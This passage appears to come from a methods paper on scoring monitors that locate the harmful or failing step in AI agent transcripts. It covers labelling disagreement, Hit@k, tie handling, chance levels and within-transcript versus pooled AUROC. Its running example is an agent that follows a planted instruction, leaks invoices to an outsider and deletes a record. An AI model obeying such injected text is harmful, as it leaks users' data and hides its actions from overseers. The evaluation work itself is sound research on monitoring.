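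The 37 matches show that the rater was consistent, but not that it was correct. Pramod and colleagues had also replaced an earlier set of onset labels with labels from a rater that could not see the attacker's goal. Of 548 transcripts, only 212 kept the same onset. In 294 the onset moved, typically to a few messages later, and in 42 the new rater found no concretely harmful action. Changing the labelling procedure evidently changes the labels far more than rerunning it does.

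| Study | Labellers | What they decided | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xie and Huo | Two developers | One decisive step per run | κ = 0.78 |
| Chen and colleagues | Experts | One decisive step per run | α = 0.64 |
| In and colleagues | Three experts | Any number of failure steps | All three marked 16.2% of the marked steps |
| Pramod and colleagues | Two model families | One onset per transcript, or none | Same message in 27 of 40 |

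These numbers can't be used to rank the four studies, because the studies used different statistics and gave labellers different amounts of freedom. Labellers who name one step under a shared guideline have less room to disagree than labellers who mark any step that looks wrong. Pramod and colleagues' raters could choose only from a list of messages that announce a tool call, which also makes matches more likely. Wang, Xie and Huo measured agreement after removing the runs most likely to cause disputes.

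High agreement among annotators would not prove that a label is useful, either. For *OS-Sentinel*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) had human annotators identify the first unsafe step in MobileRisk's 102 unsafe runs. Even a unanimous vote for the one-second wait from the previous section would not make that step the right place to block the agent.

### Ways of making labels

**Human consensus.** Annotators usually label each run independently, then discuss their differences and agree on a final label. Discussion catches slips, but it also hides which labels were in doubt. In *TrajAudit*, a third expert settled the remaining disputes, which left each run with a single label that didn't show whether it had been disputed. Annotators also know how the run ended, which can make an early mistake seem more obvious than it was. The work is slow. In MP-Bench, each expert needed about 31 minutes for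 one of the longer runs, and the whole benchmark took 346 hours.

**Votes by language models.** For ReCast-2K, a training set for failure attribution, Jin and colleagues asked three language models to name the decisive step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed in 766 runs (51%), and two agreed in another 346. The remaining 384 went to manual review.

Models can agree on the same wrong step because they share habits. The voting models read each transcript in one go. Jin and colleagues tested three other models this way on Who&When, which human experts had labelled, and the models matched the human label in only 22% to 27% of the runs from automatically assembled agent teams and 3% to 18% of those from a hand-built team. Unanimous votes are presumably more accurate than single answers, though. The monitor that Jin and colleagues trained on ReCast-2K matched the human label in 45% of the first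 group of runs and 33% of the second, more than any other method they tested, so the votes must carry real information.

Votes from different model families are more useful than repeated votes from one model. In and colleagues found that repeated samples of one model disagree less than different models do, and Pramod and colleagues found much the same. A benchmark labelled by models should be used with care on monitors from the same family, because a mistake that the monitor shares with the labeller counts as correct.

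Who&When Pro, as Jin and colleagues describe it, starts from successful runs. Its builders insert a controlled error into each run and keep the run only if it then fails. They know where the error is without having to judge the transcript. However, the benchmark contains only the kinds of error its builders thought of, and an inserted step may clash with the surrounding text in a way that an agent's own mistake would not.

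Checking the outcome isn't foolproof either, because agents behave differently each time they run. If an agent fails 30% of the time without any planted error, 30% of harmless edits will seem to turn success into failure. Rerunning the unedited transcript from the same point would show how often the agent fails without an edit.

Methods do score higher on benchmarks with planted errors. In Jin and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Luna read each run step by step and stopped at the first action it considered a serious error. It found the labelled step in 64% of Who&When Pro runs, but in only 32% of the Who&When runs from automatically assembled teams. Length explains part of the gap, since Who&When Pro runs average only 5.9 steps and a random guess is right 26% of the time, compared with 16% on the Who&When runs. But length can't explain the result on AFTraj-2K, which mixes planted and natural errors.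 The same model reached 54% there, although a random guess is right only 11% of the time. Planted errors may have more accurate labels or just be more conspicuous, but these results don't show which, because the tasks also differ.

**Checks in the application.** When harm changes stored data, a program can find the step responsible, as in the phone apps that Zhang and colleagues built. The apps' records don't show when blocking first became justified, so Zhang and colleagues had models annotate that point. Their method also misses harm that leaves no trace in an app, such as dangerous advice in a reply, and it excludes failed attempts. Agents fell for few of the attacks on their own, so a planning model drafted a course of action that the agent could follow. Agents may go wrong differently in these runs than they would unaided.

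**Replay with a correction.** Wang, Xie and Huo tested 30 of their 102 labels. For each run, the annotators rewrote the labelled step without looking at the reference solution, left everything before it unchanged, and let the agent continue. All 30 runs then succeeded, but with a sample of that size, up to about 10% of the labels could still fail the same test.

The result is good evidence that correcting the labelled step can rescue the run. It doesn't show that this is the earliest such step, since the annotators did not try correcting earlier ones. A correction written by a person may also give the agent a hint that would have rescued the run at several other points. A stricter test would insert an equally helpful correction at a neighbouring step and check whether that also rescues the run.

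### Leaving out disputed transcripts

Some benchmarks avoid disagreement by removing the transcripts that cause it. For HINTBench, Wang and colleagues had three annotators accept or reject 1,147 candidate transcripts. The annotators were unanimous on 816, and the benchmark excludes the other 331 as well as those that all three rejected. Fleiss' kappa was 0.54, but this measures agreement on whether to keep a transcript, not on which steps were risky. *TrajAudit* filtered runs before labelling. Its last filter cut the pool from 364 runs to 102 by keeping only those with exactly one failing test, because several failing tests can point to separate mistakes.

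Removing disputed transcripts leaves a set that is easier for monitors as well as for people, because a gradual drift into harm, or two mistakes of similar weight, can confuse both. Suppose a monitor finds the right step in 80% of clear transcripts and 40% of disputed ones, and that 30% of all transcripts are disputed. Its accuracy is 68% on the full set but 80% once the disputed transcripts are removed, even though it will still have to score such transcripts in use.

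The same filtering inflates human scores. On HINTBench, people reached an F1 of 89.6 out of 100 for locating risky steps to within three steps, against 59.4 for the best model. These people had trained alongside the annotators, and they saw only transcripts that all three annotators had accepted. People are probably better than the models at this task, but untrained reviewers would not reach 89.6 on ordinary transcripts.

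Some disputed transcripts are worth removing, such as those that are incoherent or lack the information needed to judge them. The rest can stay in the benchmark as a separate group with its own score.

### What disagreement does to a score

A monitor can score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, as a simple model shows. Suppose each labeller finds the true step with probability q, their errors are independent, and two labellers never make the same mistake. They then agree with probability q². A monitor that always finds the true step would match one labeller with probability q, which is higher.

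If agreement is 27 out of 40, or 0.675, then q is √0.675 ≈ 0.82. Exact-match accuracy between 0.675 and 0.82 could therefore mean that the monitor is better than the labellers, or that it has picked up a labeller's habits, such as always choosing the announcement before a tool call. If accuracy is above 0.82, then under these assumptions the monitor must be reproducing some of the labeller's mistakes.

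Label errors also shrink the measured differences between monitors. If one monitor finds the true step in 90% of transcripts and another in 80%, their scores against labels with q = 0.82 would be about 74% and 66%, which reduces the gap from 10 points to 8. Labels agreed on after discussion should be more accurate than first-round labels, so first-round agreement probably understates their accuracy.

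### Scoring with more than one label

An evaluator who has kept each annotator's label can use these labels to assess monitors. Suppose three annotators look for the first commitment in the mailbox transcript, and two choose step 4 and one chooses step 8. Monitor A selects step 8. Monitor B gives steps 4 to 9 the same risk score, so it selects step 4 if ties go to the earliest step.

| Scoring method | Monitor A | Monitor B |
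|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the majority label, step 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Average match with the three annotators | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Match with any step in the set {4, 8} | 1 | 1 |
| Ranking weighted by votes | 0.76 | 0.91 |

Scoring against each annotator separately lets us compare a monitor's agreement with the annotators to their agreement with one another. Only one of the three pairs of annotators agrees here, so the human figure is 0.33, the same as Monitor A's, even though Monitor A scores 0 under the majority label.

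Accepting a set of steps is simpler, but it makes lucky guesses more likely. A random choice among the 12 steps is right 8% of the time with one accepted step and 17% with two, so the chance level has to be recalculated. One careless annotator can also add a step that nobody else would defend. Asking annotators for reasons helps catch such steps. The experts in the study by In and colleagues had to explain every step they marked and say what the agent should have done instead.

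Weighting steps by votes gives most credit for the steps that most annotators chose. In and colleagues do this with normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), a measure of how well a ranking puts the important items first. With a linear gain, it starts from

DCG = Σ g_i / log₂(i + 1),

where g_i is the share of annotators who chose the step at rank i. Dividing by the DCG of the best possible ranking gives a score between 0 and 1. Monitor A ranks step 8 first and step 4 third, so its DCG is 0.333/1 + 0.667/2 = 0.667. The best ranking puts step 4 first and step 8 second, for a DCG of 0.877, and 0.667/0.877 is 0.76. Monitor B's 0.91 depends on the rule for ties. If the six tied steps were put in random order, it would average 0.63 and fall behind monitor A.

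On MP-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached an nDCG over the top five steps of 0.79 on the shorter runs and 0.44 on the longer ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. These figures use a variant of nDCG that gives extra weight to steps with more votes. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed close to random on Who&When because that benchmark accepts only one answer. Their results don't establish this, because they changed both the labels and the metric, and nDCG gives partial credit while exact match does not. The missing inputs that Chen and colleagues identified could also be part of the explanation. Scoring the same predictions first against one annotator and then against all three would show how much the single label matters.

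A tolerance window, which accepts near misses, helps when annotators differ by a step or so, but it would have to be very wide to cover both steps 4 and 8. Averaging the two would be worse, because it would put the onset at step 6, which no annotator chose.

When annotators disagree because they define the onset differently, reporting results under two definitions, such as the first commitment and the overt harmful action, is more informative. If one monitor does better under both, the comparison doesn't depend on which definition is used. If the ranking changes, as it does for monitors A and B, the evaluator has to say which definition suits the monitor's intended use.

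## Top-k hit rate

Hit@k is the share of unsafe transcripts in which a true step is among the k steps that the monitor scored highest. It is the simplest check once every unsafe transcript has a labelled true step, and it suits a reviewer who has time to open only some of the steps. Jin and colleagues, for example, report it for k = 1, 3 and 5.

### Ranking the steps

To compute Hit@k, sort the candidate steps of each transcript from the highest risk score to the lowest and find the rank r of the true step. The transcript is a hit if r is at most k. For n unsafe transcripts,

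Hit@k = (1/n) Σ 1[r_i ≤ k],

where r_i is the rank of the true step in transcript i, and 1[r_i ≤ k] is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. Safe transcripts have no true step and play no part, so a monitor can have a perfect Hit@k and still raise an alarm on every safe run.

In the mailbox transcript, monitor A ranks step 8 first, step 9 second and step 4 third. A's Hit@1 is 1 if the true step is the overt harmful action at step 8, but 0 if it is the first commitment at step 4. Its Hit@3 is 1 under both definitions, because its top three steps include both steps 4 and 8.

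Hit@1 is the same as step accuracy, the share of transcripts in which the monitor identifies the right step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes that score every step of a failed run and pick the highest-scored one. On the shorter runs of the Who&When benchmark, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right step 47.6% of the time, while prompting the same model gave at most 14.3%. The commercial model GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.4% with a prompt alone.

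A model that names one step directly has a Hit@1 but no Hit@3. It may also name no step. Jin and colleagues count an unreadable answer or a verdict of no error as a miss, which is reasonable because every run they test failed. But random guessing always picks a step, so a model that often names none can score below chance even if it is usually right when it does name one.

Hit@k also ignores how far down the list a missed step was. Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, make this objection about the task of filling in missing facts in a database, where a system ranks one correct answer among many candidates. With k = 3, a true step at rank 4 counts the same as one at rank 50. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) uses the exact rank instead:

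MRR = (1/n) Σ 1/r_i.

Monitor A's reciprocal rank is 1 if the true step is step 8 and 1/3 if it is step 4. MRR depends mostly on the top of the list, because dropping from rank 1 to rank 2 lowers the reciprocal rank by 0.5, while dropping from rank 10 to rank 11 lowers it by only 0.009.

### Ties

Monitor B gives steps 4 to 9 the same score, 7, so the true step could be at any rank from 1 to 6. If the order within the tie is random, each rank is equally likely. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol*, give the expected hit rate for this case:

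E[Hit@k] = max(0, min(t, k − a)) / t,

where a is the number of steps that score strictly higher than the true step, and t is the number of steps that share its score, including the true step itself. For monitor B, a is 0 and t is 6, whether the true step is 4 or 8. Its expected Hit@1 is therefore 1/6 and its expected Hit@3 is 3/6.

| Metric | Monitor A, true step 4 | Monitor A, true step 8 | Monitor B, either | Random scores |
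|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit@1 | 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Hit@3 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Hit@5 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.26 |

If the true step is step 4, monitor B does better than A on Hit@1 and reciprocal rank, but worse on Hit@3 and Hit@5.

Ties like B's are common when a language model gives the scores. *Don't Forget to Connect! Improving RAG with Graph-based Reranking* (2024) notes this about relevance ratings for documents. With ratings from 1 to 10 and a transcript of 60 steps, at least six steps must share the same score. Ties for the top score matter most. *Are We Really Making Progress in Group Recommendation?* (2026) treats them as a sign of score compression, where a system uses too little of its scale to separate the candidates.

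If the evaluator doesn't choose a rule for ties, the sorting routine determines the order of tied steps. A stable sort keeps them in their original order, so the earliest step comes first. Monitor B's Hit@1 would then be 1 if the true step is step 4 and 0 if it is step 8. A monitor that gave every step the same score would always rank step 1 first.

*Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020) says input order should work about as well as random order, because the internal numbering of database entries has nothing to do with their scores. This reasoning doesn't apply to transcripts, because their steps are in chronological order and an onset is more likely at some points in a run than at others.

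Guo and colleagues show how large the effect can be. They used 30,000 records from Amazon's beauty products, each listing one product the customer had reviewed, followed by 30 randomly sampled ones. The system they tested scored products by a few yes-or-no attributes, so every record contained ties. With ties left in input order, its Hit@10 was 0.9997. When a fixed pseudo-random rule ordered the ties instead, the same products and scores gave a Hit@10 of 0.3526, barely above the 10/31 ≈ 0.32 that random scores would give. Hit@10 hardly changed for another score, which had ties in only 0.39% of the records.

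Evaluators have also put the true answer at the top or the bottom of its tie. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2019) traces the odd results of several neural methods for filling in missing facts to putting it at the top. The paper recommends random placement, because putting the answer at the bottom penalises a method for every tie. When Jin and colleagues choose which layers of a model to read, they compute the true step's rank as one plus the number of other steps with a strictly higher score, which puts it at the top of its tie. This probably does little harm there, because scores computed from activations rarely tie. But the same formula would give monitor B a Hit@1 of 1 whichever of its six steps was the true one.

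A subtler mistake is to average the ranks before computing the metric. It appears in research on software fault localisation, where a tool scores each statement of a faulty program for suspiciousness and a developer reads the statements from the highest score down. *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2018) computes the expected rank of the first faulty statement and counts the fault as found if that rank is at most n. Monitor B's expected rank is 3.5, so its Hit@3 would be 0 and its Hit@5 would be 1, although the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.83. Reciprocal rank has the same problem, since the reciprocal of 3.5 is 0.29 but the correct value, the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, is 0.41.

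The exact expectation avoids these problems and needs no random numbers. Guo and colleagues also suggest shuffling the candidates after scoring to confirm that the result stays the same. They also suggest reporting how often a tie crosses the cutoff at rank k. Monitor B's tie crosses the cutoff at k = 1, 3 and 5, but not at k = 6, because all six steps fit.

### The chance level

If the scores are random, the true step in a transcript with T candidate steps is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to T. The chance that it is among the top k is therefore k/T, or 1 if the transcript has k or fewer candidate steps. At k = 3, this is 0.25 for 12 steps and 0.05 for 60. A Hit@3 of 0.30 is therefore 1.2 times the chance level on transcripts of 12 steps and six times the chance level on transcripts of 60.

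For a benchmark with transcripts of different lengths, the chance level is the average of k/T over the transcripts. Dividing k by the average length gives the wrong answer. Suppose one transcript has 5 steps and another has 55. At k = 3, their chance levels are 0.60 and 0.055, which average 0.33. Dividing 3 by the average length of 30 gives only 0.10, so a monitor that performs at chance, with a Hit@3 of 0.33, would seem to do about three times better than chance.

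Runs in Who&When Pro, the benchmark with planted errors, average 5.9 steps, which would suggest a random Hit@1 of 17%, but Jin and colleagues measured 26%. Simulated physical tasks, with runs of about 30 steps, raise the average. The coding runs have three steps each, so every monitor has a Hit@3 of 100% on them.

Jin and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the steps with three random seeds, which is noisy on small benchmarks. On one set of 85 runs, the random Hit@1 averaged 12.5%, with a standard deviation of 6.1 percentage points across seeds. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), who introduced Who&When in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, report random step accuracies of 19.1% on the short runs and 4.2% on the long ones. Jin and colleagues report 16.4% and 5.7%. Some of the difference is probably noise, though the two groups also used slightly different runs and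 candidate steps. Averaging 1/T over the runs gives the exact chance level and takes one line of code.

The chance level also depends on the number of candidates. *Reevaluation of Inductive Link Prediction* (2024) argues that ranking the correct answer against a small random sample makes it easy to reach a high hit rate and a high MRR. In a transcript of 30 agent messages and 30 tool results, restricting the candidates to the agent's messages raises the chance level of Hit@3 from 0.05 to 0.10.

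For MRR, the chance level on a transcript with T steps is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T)/T, which is 0.26 at 12 steps and 0.078 at 60. Hoyt and colleagues use (ln T)/(T − 1), which treats the rank as continuous and gives slightly too low values of 0.23 and 0.069.

### Several harmful steps

The discussion so far assumes that each transcript has one harmful step. When there are several, an evaluator can give credit for finding at least one of them, for finding the first, or for the share of them that the monitor finds. These versions of the metric have very different chance levels.

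Suppose m of the T steps are harmful. Random scores miss all of them only if the top k steps all come from the other T − m. The chance of at least one hit is therefore

1 − C(T − m, k) / C(T, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three harmful steps and k = 3, a transcript of 12 steps gives 1 − (9/12 × 8/11 × 7/10) = 0.62, and a transcript of 60 steps gives 0.14. If any of the six steps in the mailbox transcript's harmful span counts, the chance level of Hit@3 is 0.91. Almost any monitor would pass, and even a perfect score would be weak evidence that it can locate harm.

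The chance of finding the first harmful step is still k/T, because only one step counts. Recall at k is the share of harmful steps that are among the top k. Its chance level is also k/T, however many harmful steps there are, because each one has a k/T chance of being included.

| Metric on the mailbox transcript | Monitor A | Monitor B | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of steps 4 to 9 in the top 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
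| Step 4 in the top 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share of steps 4 to 9 in the top 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Share of steps 4 to 9 in the top 6 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 |

Three steps can cover at most half of a six-step span, so recall at k = 3 cannot exceed 0.50. At k = 6, monitor B's six highest-scored steps cover the whole span, while monitor A's omit step 6, where the agent opens the invoices.

Zou and colleagues give credit for any faulty statement, assuming that a developer who sees one can work out the others. This assumption also seems reasonable for an auditor, who can read backwards from the message sent to the outsider and soon reach the planted instruction. It is harder to defend for a monitor meant to stop the agent, because a monitor that ranked only the deletion at step 9 highly would get full credit for a step that comes after the leak.

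Recall is a better measure than a count of hits when the number of harmful steps varies widely between transcripts. Callaghan and Fischer (2023) make the same case for programs with several faults in *Improving Spectrum-Based Localization of Multiple Faults by Iterative Test Suite Reduction*. Finding two of two harmful steps is a better result than finding two of twenty, but the count is two in both cases.

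Callaghan and Fischer also measure wasted effort, the number of non-faulty items a reader must go through before reaching the first, median or last faulty one. On the mailbox transcript, a reviewer using monitor A wastes no effort before reaching the first or third harmful step. Before reaching the last one, step 6, the reviewer must also read steps 3 and 12 and has an even chance of reading step 10, which ties with step 6, so the expected wasted effort is 2.5 steps. With monitor B it is zero, because B scores all six harmful steps above every other step.

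### Transcripts of different lengths

Because the chance level depends on transcript length, a single hit rate over short and long transcripts is hard to interpret. Adding more short runs to a benchmark raises the hit rate even if the monitor hasn't improved.

One remedy is to report the results by length. *DeFA* (2026), a method for finding the step that made a run fail, found the right step in 45.8% of the Who&When runs with 11 to 32 steps, but in only 17.2% of those with 33 to 130 steps. Part of this drop would affect any method, because longer runs have more steps to choose from. A random guess is right between 3% and 9% of the time in the shorter runs and between 0.8% and 3% in the longer ones. *DeFA* was therefore 5 to 15 times as accurate as guessing on the shorter runs and 6 to 22 times as accurate on the longer ones. Its advantage over guessing may not have shrunk, but it would still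 give a reviewer the wrong step in about five out of six long runs.

Each length band needs enough transcripts to estimate accuracy reliably. Zhang, Yin and colleagues divided the 58 long runs of Who&When into five bands. In the longest band, from 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods fell to nearly zero. If the bands are about equal in size, each holds about 12 runs. A method that finds the right step in none of 12 runs could still have a true accuracy of up to about 22%.

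Another remedy is to let k grow with the transcript, for example by accepting the top quarter of the steps. This keeps the chance level near 0.25 except in very short transcripts, where rounding changes it. With five steps, a quarter must be rounded to one step or two, which gives a chance level of 0.20 or 0.40. The larger problem is that k no longer represents a fixed amount of work. A reviewer would have to check three steps in a 12-step transcript but 15 in a 60-step one, and few reviewers would be satisfied with 15 candidates.

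Hoyt and colleagues correct the score for chance instead. If H is the measured hit rate and E is its chance level, the adjusted hit rate is

(H − E) / (1 − E).

The chance-adjusted hit rate is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for random scores and negative for a monitor that does worse than random. Monitor B's expected Hit@3 of 0.50 becomes (0.50 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.33. The same hit rate on a transcript of 60 steps would become 0.47. Adjusting for chance can also reverse a comparison between datasets. Hoyt and colleagues found that one model had a higher MRR on a database with 14 entries than on one with about 40,000, but a lower MRR after adjustment.

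The correction removes the advantage of lucky guesses, but long transcripts remain harder. *DeFA*'s adjusted accuracy falls from between 0.40 and 0.44 on runs with 11 to 32 steps to between 0.15 and 0.17 on longer ones, even though the ratio to chance may stay the same or rise. The adjusted score suits a reviewer who wants to know how often the monitor will be right, while the ratio better measures how much information the monitor's scores carry.

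Hoyt and colleagues also propose dividing H − E by the standard deviation that H would have under random scores. The resulting z-score shows how unlikely the result would be by luck. With 12-step transcripts, a Hit@3 of 0.50 is 5.8 standard deviations above chance for 100 transcripts and 11.5 for 400. The z-score is useful for ruling out luck but not for comparing monitors tested on different numbers of transcripts.

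Fault localisation measures effort with the EXAM score, the share of a program that a developer must inspect before reaching the fault, so lower is better. *MBFL-DKMR* (2025) computes it as r/T, where r is the rank of the fault and T is the number of statements. This formula penalises short transcripts, because a perfect ranking scores 0.20 on five steps and 0.02 on 50. *Improving Debugging in Verification-Aware Languages Through Automated Fault Localization* (2026) counts only the non-faulty lines before the fault and divides by T − 1, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random ranking averages 0.5 at every length. When a transcript has one harmful step, subtracting this version from 1 gives the AUROC within the transcript.

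The same paper has a sensible rule for tools that rank only some of the lines. If the fault is not on the list, the rule is to assume that the developer will find it halfway through the remaining lines. This would work equally well for a monitor that lists only a few suspicious steps.

Zou and colleagues report EXAM scores only so that readers can compare their results with earlier work. On 357 real faults, a widely used technique called Ochiai had a good average EXAM score, 0.033, but placed a faulty statement in the top ten for only 44% of the faults. In a program of 100,000 statements, a score of 0.033 corresponds to 3,300 statements, which is more than any developer would read. This is less of a problem for transcripts, because 3.3% of 60 steps is only about two steps, but it would be a problem again for an agent that runs for thousands of steps.

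For most purposes, it is clearest to report Hit@k at a fixed k for each length band, with the exact chance level beside it. The adjusted hit rate works well when a comparison needs a single number.

### ReCast against random and first-step guesses

Jin and colleagues compared ReCast, their trained monitor, with two baselines that ignore the transcript's content. One ranks the steps at random and the other always names the first candidate step. Jin and colleagues tested all three on the short and long runs of Who&When and on the Captain-Agent and Magentic-One sets from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Those two sets are named after the agent systems that produced them. Captain-Agent assembles a new team of agents for each task, while Magentic-One uses a fixed team.

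| Hit@1, % | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | Captain-Agent | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step | 16.1 | 1.7 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| Random | 16.4 | 5.7 | 12.5 | 5.9 |
| OAT | 9.7 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| MASPrism | 33.9 | 5.2 | 18.8 | 7.8 |
| ReCast | 45.4 | 33.3 | 35.7 | 27.0 |

The first candidate step was the true one in 20 of the 124 short runs and only one of the 58 long ones, so a preference for the first step can't explain ReCast's results. This comparison doesn't rule out a preference for another step, such as step 3.

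Before correction for chance, ReCast scores 12 points higher on the short Who&When runs than on the long ones. After correction, its scores are 0.35 and 0.29, so the gap is about half as large. With the random accuracies that Zhang, Yin and colleagues report, the corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.30, and most of the gap disappears. Noise in the chance level can evidently change the conclusion.

Some methods did worse than chance. OAT learns how a model's activations develop over successful runs and gives a high score to steps that depart from this pattern. It identified the right step in 3 of the 85 Captain-Agent runs, fewer than expected from random guessing. This may be because a run looks most unusual after the mistake, when its consequences appear, so the highest scores fall too late. Zhang, Yin and colleagues had a similar result with GPT-4o in 2025. When it read the whole transcript at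 once, it identified the right step in about 13% of the short runs, compared with 19% for random guessing.

The choice of k can also hide a large difference between two monitors. MASPrism, which needs no training, uses the probability a small language model assigns to each step and the model's attention to earlier steps. On the Captain-Agent runs, its Hit@5 is 75.3% and ReCast's is 78.0%, a difference of about two runs in 85. But MASPrism's Hit@1 is 18.8% and ReCast's is 35.7%, a difference of about 14 runs.

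When the true step is among MASPrism's top five, MASPrism ranks it first 25% of the time, hardly more than the 20% that a random order would give. When the true step is among ReCast's top five, ReCast ranks it first 46% of the time. MASPrism narrows the transcript to at most five candidate steps before ranking them, and it seems to be good at choosing the candidates but not at ordering them.

The two monitors' Hit@5 values, 75% and 78%, also need to be compared with chance, but Jin and colleagues do not report a chance level for Hit@5. The chance level for Hit@5 can be at most five times that for Hit@1. If chance for Hit@1 is about 12.5%, random scores could reach a Hit@5 of up to 63% on these runs, which would make the monitors' results less impressive than they appear.

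Changing k can reverse a ranking. Jin and colleagues also trained ReCast on the activations of a model with 0.8 billion parameters instead of 27 billion. On the short Who&When runs, the smaller version had a lower Hit@1 (38.2% against 45.4%) but a slightly higher Hit@3 (74.7% against 72.3%). The difference at k = 3 is small enough to be noise, but readers who saw only Hit@3 would have no reason to prefer the larger model.

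The right k depends on how the monitor's ranking will be used. If a system automatically rolls the agent back to just before the highest-scored step, Hit@1 is the relevant figure. For a human reviewer, k should be the number of steps the person will open. *MBFL-DKMR* justifies k = 5 by citing earlier research in which about 74% of developers inspected only the top five items on a list of suspicious code. Reviewers of agent transcripts may open more or fewer steps than that, so an organisation that employs them should count how many they open.

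## Step-level AUROC, pooled and within transcripts

AUROC uses the whole ranking, whereas hit@k depends only on whether the true step is among the top k. For step-level AUROC, the positives are the harmful steps and the negatives are the other candidate steps, called ordinary steps here.

Pooled AUROC compares every harmful step with every ordinary step in the benchmark, including steps from different transcripts. Within-transcript AUROC compares harmful and ordinary steps only when they come from the same transcript, then averages over transcripts. The two can differ widely, and only within-transcript AUROC isolates how well the score locates the harmful step in a transcript.

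### AUROC in a single transcript

Suppose a transcript has p harmful steps and n ordinary ones, which gives p × n pairs. Then

AUROC = (pairs in which the harmful step scores higher + half the ties) / (p × n).

Suppose step 4, the first commitment, is the only positive in the mailbox transcript. Monitor A gives it a 6, which is higher than nine of the other eleven scores and lower than those of steps 8 and 9, so A's AUROC is 9/11 = 0.82. Monitor B gives it a 7, which is higher than six scores and tied with five, so B's AUROC is (6 + 2.5)/11 = 0.77.

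| Positives | Negatives | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4 | All other steps | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Step 8 | All other steps | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Steps 4 to 9 | Steps 1 to 3 and 10 to 12 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Step 4 | Steps 1 to 3 and 10 to 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the top row, monitor A loses points because it ranks sending the invoices and the deletion above the commitment. Those steps are harmful too, so counting this as a mistake seems harsh. The bottom row avoids the problem by leaving steps 5 to 9 out of the comparison. When the whole span counts as positive, monitor B gets a perfect AUROC because all six harmful steps outscore all six ordinary ones, but its scores don't show which harmful step came first.

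If a transcript has T candidate steps and one true step, at rank r without ties, the formula simplifies to

AUROC = (T − r) / (T − 1).

A true step at rank 11 of 101 therefore has an AUROC of 0.90, but a reviewer who opened the ten highest-scored steps would miss the harm, and Hit@10 is 0. AUROC can thus be high on a long transcript even when the ranking is useless to a busy reviewer. On a transcript of three steps, rank 2 gives an AUROC of only 0.50. The advantage of AUROC over Hit@k is that random scores average 0.5 at every transcript length.

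### Splitting pooled AUROC

Let K₁ be the number of pairs from the same transcript and W₁ the number of those in which the harmful step wins, with a tie as half a win. Let K₂ and W₂ be the same counts for pairs from different transcripts. Then

pooled = (W₁ + W₂) / (K₁ + K₂).

W₁/K₁ is the within-transcript AUROC, and W₂/K₂ is the AUROC between transcripts. If λ = K₁/(K₁ + K₂) is the share of pairs that come from the same transcript, this becomes

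pooled = λ · within + (1 − λ) · between.

"Within" here weights each transcript by its number of pairs. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, splits pooled AUROC this way for a language model's attempts at maths problems, and Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, do the same for agent runs. For steps, the share is

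λ = Σ p_i n_i / (Σ p_i × Σ n_i),

where p_i and n_i are the numbers of harmful and ordinary steps in transcript i.

This share is usually small. If a benchmark has N unsafe transcripts with one true step each, every ordinary step forms N pairs, and only one of those pairs includes the true step from its own transcript. So λ = 1/N, even if the transcripts differ in length. With 100 transcripts, λ is 1%, and raising the within-transcript AUROC from 0.5 to 1 would add only 0.005 to the pooled AUROC through that term.

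Safe transcripts lower λ further, because they add ordinary steps but no true ones. If the 100 unsafe transcripts have 12 steps each, adding 100 safe ones of the same length reduces λ to 0.5%, and adding 900 instead reduces it to 0.09%.

Pairs of steps from different transcripts carry some information about localisation, because a harmful step that stands out in its own transcript will often score higher than ordinary steps in other transcripts. But these pairs also reflect any difference in the general level of scores between transcripts, and pooled AUROC cannot separate the two effects.

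### How the two versions disagree

Suppose transcript 1 has ten steps, five of them harmful, and a monitor scores all ten at 9. Transcript 2 has ten safe steps, all scored 1. The 25 pairs within transcript 1 are ties and count as 12.5 wins. In the other 50 pairs, a harmful step from transcript 1 scores higher than a safe step from transcript 2. Pooled AUROC is therefore 62.5/75 = 0.83, even though the scores don't distinguish harmful steps from safe ones within transcript 1.

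Pooled AUROC can also be lower than within-transcript AUROC. Suppose two transcripts each have ten steps, one of them harmful. In the first, the harmful step scores 3 and the other nine score 1. In the second, the harmful step scores 9 and the other nine score 5. The harmful step has the highest score in each transcript, so within-transcript AUROC is 1. But the harmful step in the first transcript scores lower than all nine ordinary steps in the second. The harmful step therefore scores higher in only 27 of the 36 pooled pairs of harmful and ordinary steps, and pooled AUROC is 27/36 = 0.75.

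| Example | λ | Within | Between | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every step of a transcript | 1/3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Harmful step always first, but on different scales | 1/2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Anyone who compared these monitors by pooled AUROC would choose the one that cannot locate harm.

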